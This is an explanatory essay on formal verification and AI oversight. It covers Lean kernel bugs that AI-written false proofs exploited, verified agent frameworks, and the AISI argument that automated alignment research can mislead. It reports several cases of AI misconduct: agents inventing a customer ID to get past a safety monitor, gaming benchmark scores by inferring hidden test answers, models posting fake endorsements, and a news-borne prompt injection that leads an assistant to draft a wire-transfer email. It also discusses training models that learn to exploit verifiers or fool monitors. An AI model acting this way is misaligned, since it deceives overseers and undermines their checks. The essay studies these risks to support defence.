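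Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the report. De Moura's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes the bug as a mistake in the kernel's code, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic. The kernel left out a check on certain definitions. Lean's ordinary front end makes that check, so only a program that bypassed the front end and passed a definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug.

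Comparator, the tool that checks whether a proof matches a trusted statement, did not help because it relies on the kernel to judge the proof. Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 acknowledges that the bug worked even against people who used Comparator.

The disproof also got past older versions of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. These versions did not have Lean's bug but had a different one, and the disproof used both bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

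### More bugs in Lean and Rocq

The Collatz bug was one of several. A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026, that bug did not affect Comparator users, because the attacker's program had to run in the same process as the kernel.

The developers then reviewed the kernel more systematically. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve kernel changes, including the fixes for the two July bugs. In the notes, the developers describe five of the problems as soundness bugs or issues and say that two of these, including the Collatz bug, affected users of Comparator. Most of the other changes add checks.

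Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more problems after using the company's internal models to look for them. Two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime, and each could lead to a proof of a contradiction. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 announced the fixes. The table compares the three problems with the Collatz bug.

| Problem in Lean | Did nanoda have it too? |
|---|---|
| Missing check on certain definitions (the Collatz bug) | No, but an older version had a separate bug |
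| Stored answers that made a result depend on earlier questions | No |
| Mistake in deciding whether an expression is a proposition | Yes |
| Counter in the runtime that could overflow | No |

The same release replaced an outdated version of GMP, the library Lean uses for calculations with very large numbers. Errors in older versions could produce wrong results in rare cases. Like the runtime, GMP was part of the trusted base even though it contained none of the kernel's code.

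In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the proof exploited a mismatch in one of Lean's text-handling functions, not a kernel bug. The function's logical definition and its compiled version gave different answers on some inputs. Lean has an optional feature that accepts the result of running compiled code as a step in a proof, which let the company combine the two answers to obtain a contradiction.

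The feature adds an extra axiom to the proof, and Lean lists that axiom if the user asks. Anyone who allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, as Comparator users normally do, would therefore have rejected the joke proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

Other proof assistants have similar problems. People working with AI tools found seven bugs in Rocq. In August, Red Hat (2026) recorded a Rocq flaw that also allowed a proof of a contradiction. The system could report that a consistency check was on when the kernel was no longer applying it. The Collatz episode prompted a post on the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's blog, Machine Logic. The post, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

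These bugs matter much less to people checking their own work than to people checking someone else's. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, all three problems Selsam reported require a deliberately constructed input. A mathematician is very unlikely to produce one by accident, but an overseer who accepts proofs from an AI system that may be trying to deceive them cannot rely on such inputs being rare.

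### How much independent kernels help

An independent kernel is a second program that checks the same proof. If its programmers wrote it separately, a false proof can pass both kernels only by exploiting a bug in each or a bug they share. The Collatz disproof needed two unrelated bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught it.

This protection is weaker when the kernels have a common origin. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, also had the Collatz bug because its programmers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Programmers working separately can also make the same mistake. nanoda accepted the false proof in the third row of the table, although Lean's developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it. For these two bugs, running all three checkers would have been safer than running the official kernel and only one other.

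Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, had 36 entries in late November, written in languages including Rust and COBOL. Some are variants of one another, so fewer than 36 are independent. The official kernel and nanoda correctly rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the tests, while several experimental checkers accepted at least one. The tests include known faults, so a perfect score does not rule out undiscovered bugs.

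Running another kernel also takes little compute. The official kernel needed about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib. nanoda took 16 minutes, and the fastest entry took about one.

None of this is a reason to doubt the major AI proofs of 2026. Several kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months after its September release. The arena's tests also include a large proof called "navier-stokes-euler", which the official kernel, nanoda and many others accept. Its name suggests that it comes from the Lean proof that OpenAI posted with its Navier–Stokes result. Cook considered that Lean proof an overlooked part of the announcement in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. A false proof would have had to get past all of these kernels, and nobody has found any sign of that.

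Another approach is to prove that the checker is correct. Kumar and colleagues did this for Candle, and Lean programmers are working on a similar proof for lean4lean. The lean4lean proof would still depend on the hardware and on a correct description of Lean's logic. That description is hard to write because some of Lean's rules for definitions are complicated, and nobody has yet finished describing all of them mathematically. Those rules were involved in the Collatz bug.

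### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists have bet $256 on whether an AI system will produce a false proof that fools experts for longer. One is a researcher with about eight years' experience in formal methods who also works in computer security. The other writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. The loser will donate the money to a charity the winner chooses.

The researcher wins if, within a year of the bet, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

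- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it, for example because it claims an important result.
- It is flawed, and finding the flaw takes at least 48 hours despite their attention.

The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement.

The researcher's main argument is that training could teach models to exploit bugs in Lean. AI companies want to train models on tasks that a program can mark, and proving theorems in Lean is perhaps the best example. If a model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof, it gets the same reward for a real proof as for one that exploits a bug. Models trained in this way have repeatedly learned to cheat on programming tasks, and the researcher sees no reason why Lean should be different. A company might also use AI monitors to look for false proofs, but training against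 the monitors could teach a model to fool them too. The researcher thinks such a model could probably fool many people as well.

Security experience supports the same conclusion. Attackers have even exploited the physical behaviour of memory chips, which most programmers never think about. An AI system can also produce millions of lines of code, far more than anyone can read, and hide a small exploit among them.

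The Lean programmer agrees with much of this. They expect people to find more soundness bugs and AI systems to exploit some of them. But they doubt that a false proof would go undetected for two days if people who know Lean well were examining it, because exploits tend to be fragile. When someone wrote out the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code and loaded it again, Lean reported an error before the definition reached the kernel. Experts could automatically run that test and many others on every definition in a proof.

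These exploits also leave traces. Code that changes how Lean works has to use certain unusual commands, and a simple text search can find many of them. Comparator reduces a proof to a file of definitions and logical steps, with no executable code. Experts can examine that file on a clean system without giving the AI system another chance to interfere.

The Collatz disproof does not settle the bet. Three days passed between its publication and Gopinathan's report, but the bet's 48 hours measure how long a flaw goes undetected while experts are examining the proof. People who reviewed the disproof could see that it was cheating. It was also a demonstration, and a system trying to deceive its overseers would probably hide the trick more carefully.

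The programmer seems to have the stronger case about bugs in Lean. Few people would believe a surprising result from a new proof without trying several kernels, and a bug that gets past all of them would be hard to find. The researcher seems more likely to win through a misformalisation, because every kernel would accept the proof. Experts missed such mistakes in the *Annals* statements even after careful review, and the Lean programmer admits to having thought less about this possibility.

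## Proposals to let AI act only through checked outputs

People who trust Lean can accept a proof from an AI system that they don't trust at all. Some researchers want to apply the same approach to powerful AI, letting it affect the world only through outputs that a machine has checked.

### An AI that can only prove theorems

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered an extreme version of the idea in an imaginary conversation between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, since that sounds safer than one that acts. Bob replies that an AI much cleverer than people could use its answers to manipulate them. Alice then proposes sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon and limiting its answers to a few bits. Bob objects that if people ask which of two policies is better, the AI can still steer them towards whichever suits it.

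Alice's final design works like this:

1. People choose a mathematical statement in advance.
2. The AI writes a proof of it from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.
3. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not.
4. Thermite destroys the verifier, so nobody ever reads the proof.

Bob agrees that this might work. Because people chose the question and mathematics determines the answer, the AI can choose only whether and when to hand over a proof it has found. The operators can remove the choice of timing by reading the result at a fixed hour.

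Withholding proofs is harder to prevent. If the AI can prove all ten statements on a list, it can produce any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of ones and zeros by choosing which proofs to submit. If people base their next questions on the answers, the AI could steer what they ask. They could commit to all their questions beforehand, but then they couldn't use earlier answers to choose later questions. The design also needs a sound verifier. If the verifier had a bug like those found in Lean's kernel in 2026, the AI could get a 1 for a false statement.

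Bob still objects that the machine is useless for protecting the world from dangerous AI. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save anyone. He accepts that some fields of mathematics would advance by decades, but he thinks research on safe AI would gain a month at most, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. If the AI suggested theorems too, people would be reading its ideas again, and it would have many more ways to influence them.

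AI systems can now do the job Alice had in mind, and mathematicians care a great deal about the answers. Nobody can yet explain the whole AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so most of what people have learned from it so far is the single bit in Alice's example, that the hypothesis is true. This does much less to answer Bob's complaint, because the Riemann hypothesis does not make any AI system safer. Theorems about software are more promising, but someone who wants safe software needs the program itself as well as knowing that one exists.

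### Solutions that are quick to check

Alice's design extends to any problem whose solutions are quick to check, however hard they are to find. Satisfiability is an example, because a checker only has to substitute the values it receives into the formula. Writing a program that meets a specification is another, provided the program comes with a proof that it does.

Many problems have more than one solution, so the AI can decide which one people see. For example, three of the four ways to assign true or false to *x*₀ and *x*₁ satisfy the formula "*x*₀ or *x*₁". There are endless correct sorting programs, and some do more than sort. The checker would accept any of these solutions, and the AI could pick the one that served its own purposes.

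People can remove this freedom by asking for one particular solution, such as the shortest, with ties settled by alphabetical order. The checker must then also confirm that no shorter solution exists, which is harder because no example can prove that something doesn't exist. In an *interactive proof*, the checker does this by asking the AI a series of partly random questions, which will almost certainly catch an AI that has made a false claim. In principle, the method covers every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. It is unclear how much extra computing the AI would need to answer the questions.

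These proposals do not correct a bad specification. If people asked for the shortest program that returns numbers in order, they would probably get one that always returns an empty list.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to apply the idea behind proof-carrying code to AI systems and the machines they use. An AI system that proposed an action would have to supply a proof that the action met certain safety rules, and trusted hardware would not act without one, whatever the AI's motives. Tegmark and Omohundro would put such checks on drones, DNA synthesis machines and the processors that run AI.

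They expect that the programs in use would generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily. A neural network would discover a useful method, and other tools would turn it into ordinary code with a proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example using addition, which has a very clear specification. An automated tool worked out how a network added numbers and wrote the method as Python code. Researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the method adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training.

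Tegmark and Omohundro would leave specifications to people, with AI helping to make them complete. They say it is "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and a proof of this that covered the SSH program and all its libraries would have ruled out the XZ backdoor. They also want developers to be able to prove that an AI system never lies, but they don't give a specification for that.

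In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of such proposals as *guaranteed safe AI*. Each has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right

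A heating controller shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the target is 20°C and the room starts at that temperature. In the world model, the controller halves any difference from the target each minute, and the weather then adds or subtracts up to 1 degree. The specification is that the room stays within 3 degrees of the target. The proof rests on a stronger claim, that the difference never exceeds 2 degrees. This is true at the start, and if it is true in one minute, the difference in the next is at most

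2/2 + 1 = 2 degrees.

So it is always true. The verifier has only a line of arithmetic to check, although the weather could follow infinitely many patterns.

If somebody leaves a window open in winter and the room loses 3 degrees a minute, the difference can reach 2/2 + 3 = 4 degrees, which breaks the specification. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a room with the window shut.

### Dickson's objections

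Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people most want to prevent are physical. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that certain internal faults would not make the software fail, and nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

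Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. To start simulating a body, researchers would also need extremely detailed measurements of it.

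Dickson adds that, in practice, someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesis machine must still check that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof, with no defects or secret changes. A user of a chatbot on a distant server has no way to check this.

One reader replied to the post that Dickson was attacking more ambitious claims than the proposals make. For example, one aim is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of sequences to refuse but no simulation of a human body. The reply seems right about this example, though such a machine might still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

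Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He also cited a prediction that AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, which he thought would make many safety applications possible. If anything, that prediction was too cautious. But AI's success at proving theorems doesn't refute Dickson, who had also expected AI to help with proofs and thought the hardest work would be building the models and writing the specifications.

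Another reader, who likes proof-carrying code, pointed out that the problem arises even when no physical object is involved. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would require an exact description of every database it might contact.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas now has more modest aims. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. ARIA hoped to offer numerical safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aircraft. The programme began in mid-2024 and has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, the first director,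 who is now a technical adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann says that AI has advanced faster than the programme expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools. Ammann also says that governments have become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. ARIA says that events disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which matters because a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from an AI system that people can use without it.

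ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. It then invited teams to apply by 1 July 2026 for funding either to build and verify security-critical software or to attack it. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Ammann notes that in an earlier US defence programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter.

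The change brings the programme closer to what Dickson thought achievable, although ARIA gives different reasons for it. ARIA still aims to work on physical systems, and Ammann hopes to move on to areas such as energy and transport as the tools improve. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Part of the money pays for ways to help people write and inspect specifications. Ammann expects this to matter more as AI systems take over the proofs, because trust will then rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic, broadly supports using AI to produce verified software but argues that doing so cannot replace work on AI safety.

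### Containment verification

Another way to avoid modelling the physical world is to prove something about the software between an AI model and everything else. An AI agent usually consists of a model and a *framework*, an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. If the model requests a file, the framework reads it and returns the contents. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that one such framework obeys certain rules whatever the model requests.

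They chose PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, and a version of its interface with four types of action. They proved three rules:

- The agent reads files only inside its workspace folder.
- It uses only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a set number of steps.

The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests. It first shows that the rules hold before the agent starts, and then that if they hold before a step, they also hold after it, for every request the interface allows. The rules therefore hold however long the agent runs. This is the same kind of argument as the proof that insertion sort works for lists of any length.

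Moon and Varshney applied the argument to a simple description of the framework. They then proved that every step in a more detailed description matches a step in the simple one, so the rules also hold for the detailed one. Dafny checked both proofs and translated the verified program into Python.

The theorem does not require anyone to predict the model's behavior or identify its goals, and it remains true however capable the model is. Few AI safety methods can offer that. But the guarantee assumes what Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. If the agent can open a network connection some other way, the theorem does not cover what it sends over that connection.

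The interface must also be narrow. A proof that an agent uses only approved tools guarantees very little if one of those tools can run any command on a computer, as is the case for many coding agents. PocketFlow has four types of action, far fewer than most working agents need, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks for future work.

The trusted base includes the rules, Dafny, and the code that turns the model's text into requests. The proof does not cover timing, programs running at the same time, or faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware. A more capable model might be better at finding such faults, so Moon and Varshney recommend also running the verified framework inside a conventional sandbox. They note that sandboxes have faults too, citing a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

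Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and one result shows why people still need to read them. The second agent that Moon and Varshney tested read documents from an approved list, but the template for its safety rules mentioned only approved tools. When Claude could see the agent's code, it left the record of tool use empty because documents were not tools. The rule "every tool on record is approved" was then true because no tools were on record, and nothing restricted which documents the agent read. Dafny accepted the proof, which also passed three extra checks meant to catch weak specifications.

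When Claude could not see the code, it treated each document as a tool, and the rule did restrict what the agent could read. Moon and Varshney suggest testing that every rule applies to something, which would catch this mistake but not a rule that applies to the wrong thing.

### Two rules for an agent

Suppose a company gives an agent two rules, "never write outside this folder" and "never mislead the user". The first has an obvious formal version:

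*For every action the agent takes, if the action writes to a file, then that file is inside the folder.*

Moon and Varshney proved a rule like this for reading files, and one for writing would have the same form. Someone first has to settle details such as whether deleting a file counts as writing to it. The rule should also use a file's real location, because a shortcut inside the folder may point to a file outside it. A program can then decide every case from the requested action and the file's location, without knowing why the agent wants to write there.

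The second rule has no such version today. A rule that every statement the agent makes must be true would not work, because a program could not check it without a reliable record of the facts, and because true statements can still mislead. If an agent deletes ten failing tests and reports that all the remaining tests pass, its report is true but misleads anyone who doesn't know about the deletion.

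Another attempt, "the user never comes to believe something false because of what the agent said", is closer to what people mean. To check it, a program would need information about what the user already believed and what they would infer from each sentence, since the same report may mislead a new employee but not an experienced one. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness, deception and manipulation outside the scope of their method because judging them means interpreting what the AI system said.

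A program can check whether an agent followed some parts of the second rule. For example, it can check that the number of passing tests in a report matches the log, or that the report lists every deleted file. These checks are useful, but an agent could pass them all and still leave out the most important fact.

Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, are more optimistic about rules for content. They imagine a financial company whose AI assistant reads the news and can act only by drafting emails for a manager to review. An attacker plants an instruction in a news article, and the assistant drafts an email telling a client to wire money. The busy manager sends it. A list of approved tools would not have prevented this, because the assistant used only the tool it was allowed to use.

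Kumar and Jha propose a rule that news may inform a summary but may not lead the assistant to recommend an action, and they say the company could have expressed and enforced it. But whether a sentence recommends something depends on its meaning, and even "clients who moved early did well" can be a recommendation. A program could enforce a cruder rule, such as a ban on copying bank details from news articles into emails. That ban would have stopped this attack, but not one that relied on persuasion alone.

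A rule limiting what an agent can contact can sometimes make a rule that requires judging its messages unnecessary. If AISI had let Mythos 5 contact only the simulated network, the model could not have posted its fake endorsements, and nobody would have had to judge whether they were sincere. This works when the agent doesn't need the blocked channel for its job, but an agent that writes reports for a user has to be able to write to that user.

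### A survey of 38 studies

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for AI agents. It rates the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims "very low", the bottom grade, usually because the claim came from one or two studies of narrow tasks. When three of the researchers repeated the search in September, they found ten eligible studies that the first search should have caught.

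The survey identifies translation from ordinary language into formal rules as the main bottleneck. In one benchmark, AI models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for stating a problem's starting position and goal. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its answers described the right problem. The best model with special training got 34.2% right.

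It is easy to write a valid rule with the wrong meaning. Suppose a manager says, "Send the report to Ana once Ben has approved it." A rule translated from this might require Ben to approve the report and Ana to receive it, but not require the approval to come first. An agent could then send the report immediately and ask Ben afterwards, and even a perfect checker would find no violation of the rule.

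GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. But the errors in the hand-written *Annals* statements suggest that even careful work will leave some mistranslations. A company's instructions to an agent are also usually vaguer than a published theorem.

Checking a plan is quick if the developer fixes the agent's workflow in advance. A tool called AgentProof checked workflows with up to 5,000 steps and decision points in less than a second. Of the 18 workflows in its test, 55% broke a rule about human approval. But most agents decide what to do as they go, so a checker can examine only the next action or the next few.

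Blocking bad actions one at a time may leave an agent unable to finish its work. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues call this problem the "verifier tax". When the monitor blocked one action, the agents often tried another, such as inventing a customer's identification number to get past a security check.

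The study used only two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which might have failed many of the tasks without a monitor. Nobody has repeated it with the same set-up. The result still shows that the number of blocked actions is a poor measure of success, since an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions will produce a high count without doing any useful work.

A system called Agent-C had better results with a different method. It restricts the model's output as the model writes, so that the model produces a permitted action, rather than refusing a forbidden action after the model requests it. With Agent-C, GPT-5 followed the rules in 100% of cases, up from 83.7%, and its score for completing tasks rose from 66.1% to 70.6%, so enforcement does not have to make an agent less useful. GPT-5 is much stronger than the two models in the other study, which may explain part of the difference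 in results.

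## The UK AI Security Institute's argument about automated alignment research

An AI agent can obey every rule about files and tools and still reach the wrong conclusion in a research report. This matters because AI companies hope agents will do much of the research on making later, more capable models safe. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues, all then at AISI, argued that this plan could lead a company to release a dangerous model while believing it was safe, even if no agent was trying to cause harm.

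Under the plan, people hand over more of the research with each generation of models. They first satisfy themselves that the current agents are not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Those agents then help to study the next model. If the evidence suggests that it isn't scheming either, the company deploys it, and it joins them in studying its successor. The hope is that each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so the existing agents can do the research needed to make it safe.

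Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which here is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. The estimate has to be *calibrated*, meaning that if assessors give many models a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 of them should be safe. A mistake can carry forward, because a model that wrongly passes will help assess the next one.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the possibility that honest work could produce a convincing but wrong assessment of the next model's safety. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Scheming agents might sabotage the research, or everyone might work honestly and find no way to make the next model safe, in which case people would at least know they had failed.

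### Why researchers measure substitutes

It is unsafe to give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. Researchers instead test whether a model lies under pressure, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or train a small model to misbehave and see whether their methods detect the misbehavior.

Suppose a model answers honestly in 9,990 of 10,000 tests. A program can check that count, but a person has to interpret what it means for safety. That requires judging whether the model would also be honest when a lie would gain it far more, or when it could tell that nobody was testing it.

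Scientists in other fields make similar judgements and often get them wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually changed their minds, and the delay did little damage. An AI company's mistake may not be so harmless, because the company could discover it only by releasing a dangerous model.

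*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". It examines whether AI can speed up alignment research as much as research on making models more capable. People who want a more capable model can usually train one, measure its performance and try again.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers, mainly because of how developers train models. If people reward the research that looks best to them, a model learns to avoid the mistakes they notice. For example, if a model tends to make 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise 90 of them, perfect training on the reviewers' verdicts would remove those 90 and leave the other ten. The research would improve, but a clean review would no longer be evidence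 about whether any of those ten kinds were present.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that. This mistake is easy to fix once someone spots it, but models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they could also recognise a test from details a person would never check.

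Agents can also write more than people have time to review carefully, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow. Mathematicians faced both problems with the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they could check that proof with several kernels. Alignment researchers can't use a kernel to check whether the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. If agents also begin to design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect every later project that tries to score better on it.

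One reader of the paper objected that people will trust AI-written research less. They might give a million AI-written papers the weight of a few thousand human-written ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This is a reasonable prediction about cautious researchers, but to discount the papers by the right amount, they would need to know how often the papers are wrong and whether the errors tend to occur together.

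### Ten studies with one possible flaw

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much shared errors matter. A company runs ten studies of a new model. A safe model passes every study, and an unsafe one passes each study half the time. The new model passes all ten.

If the studies are independent, an unsafe model had a (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 chance of producing ten passes. The passes therefore favour safety by 1,024 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.1%.

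Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a flaw that makes every model pass. An unsafe model then passes them all with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101.

The evidence favours safety by only about 10 to 1, so the person who began with even odds should put the chance of an unsafe model at about 9%, even though the results are the same as before and all ten studies may have been carried out perfectly.

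More studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Studies passed | Odds for safety if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Varying the methods helps much more. If five studies use one method and five use another, and each method has an independent 10% chance of a flaw, then if all ten pass, the odds favour safety by about 61 to 1. An automated research programme could easily produce a thousand studies, but the table suggests that the company should focus on finding methods that would fail for different reasons.

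Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. A reviewer might notice that, but other connections are harder to see, because a group of results can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, a toss of two fair coins produces three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing any one of these tells you nothing about either of the others, but knowing two settles the third.

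The connections can also change. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper based on the assumption that models couldn't do this would become unreliable at once. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced mortgage securities using correlations from years of rising house prices, and those correlations changed when prices fell.

There is evidence that different AI systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially for accurate models and for those from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because any two forecasters who think an event is unlikely will both be wrong if it happens.

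Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of a panel of AI reviewers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between votes from the same model on a test of judging AI replies. It was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *n* votes with correlation *ρ* are worth:

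*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 0.94, ten votes are worth about 1.06 independent ones, and with *ρ* = 0.7 they are worth about 1.4.

A company could ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers to reduce the connections people must consider, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes use a network of probabilities to map how their evidence fits together. This could help with dependencies that somebody has recognised.

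### Research that a machine can score

Some alignment research can be scored, and AI agents are already good at that kind. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, often wrongly. The task is to train a stronger model on those labels so that it does as well as it would with correct ones.

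The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and training on correct labels would have brought the student to 80%, the score is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

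The agents also gamed the score in four ways, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted:

- They found shortcuts in the data. In the maths task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one.
- They trained with many random starting points and kept whichever scored best.
- They worked out some of the hidden test answers from changes in their score.
- In the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.

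When the researchers patched the set-up, the agents found new tricks. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so the 0.97 probably overstates how good their method was. The best method did work on maths and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it, which suggests much of the improvement was real. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected the problem was how they had adapted the method.

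A follow-up in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered problems closer to everyday safety work. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The top method for each fault also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

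Cheating was rarer this time. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in most of those cases an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. The set-up was stricter, with hidden test data and a second AI system that read the code before each run.

Another automatic check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Every method still passed, because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

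They also had a model work out how to train a stronger one, as the generational plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on this with an early version of the somewhat stronger Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results are impressive, but they are for problems that somebody had already turned into benchmarks. Chen and colleagues cite the AISI paper and say that their own findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Another version of their study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Wen and colleagues expect that designing good measures for agents to optimise will become the hardest part of alignment research. Designing these measures largely involves the judgement about substitutes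 that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, had already considered in 2025 how far such work could go. He divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In *number-go-up* research, they ask whether a precise measurement has improved. Both Anthropic experiments belong here.
- In *normal science*, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether its predictions come true and whether the mathematics is correct.
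- In *conceptual research*, neither experiments nor formal methods settle much, so people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future are examples.

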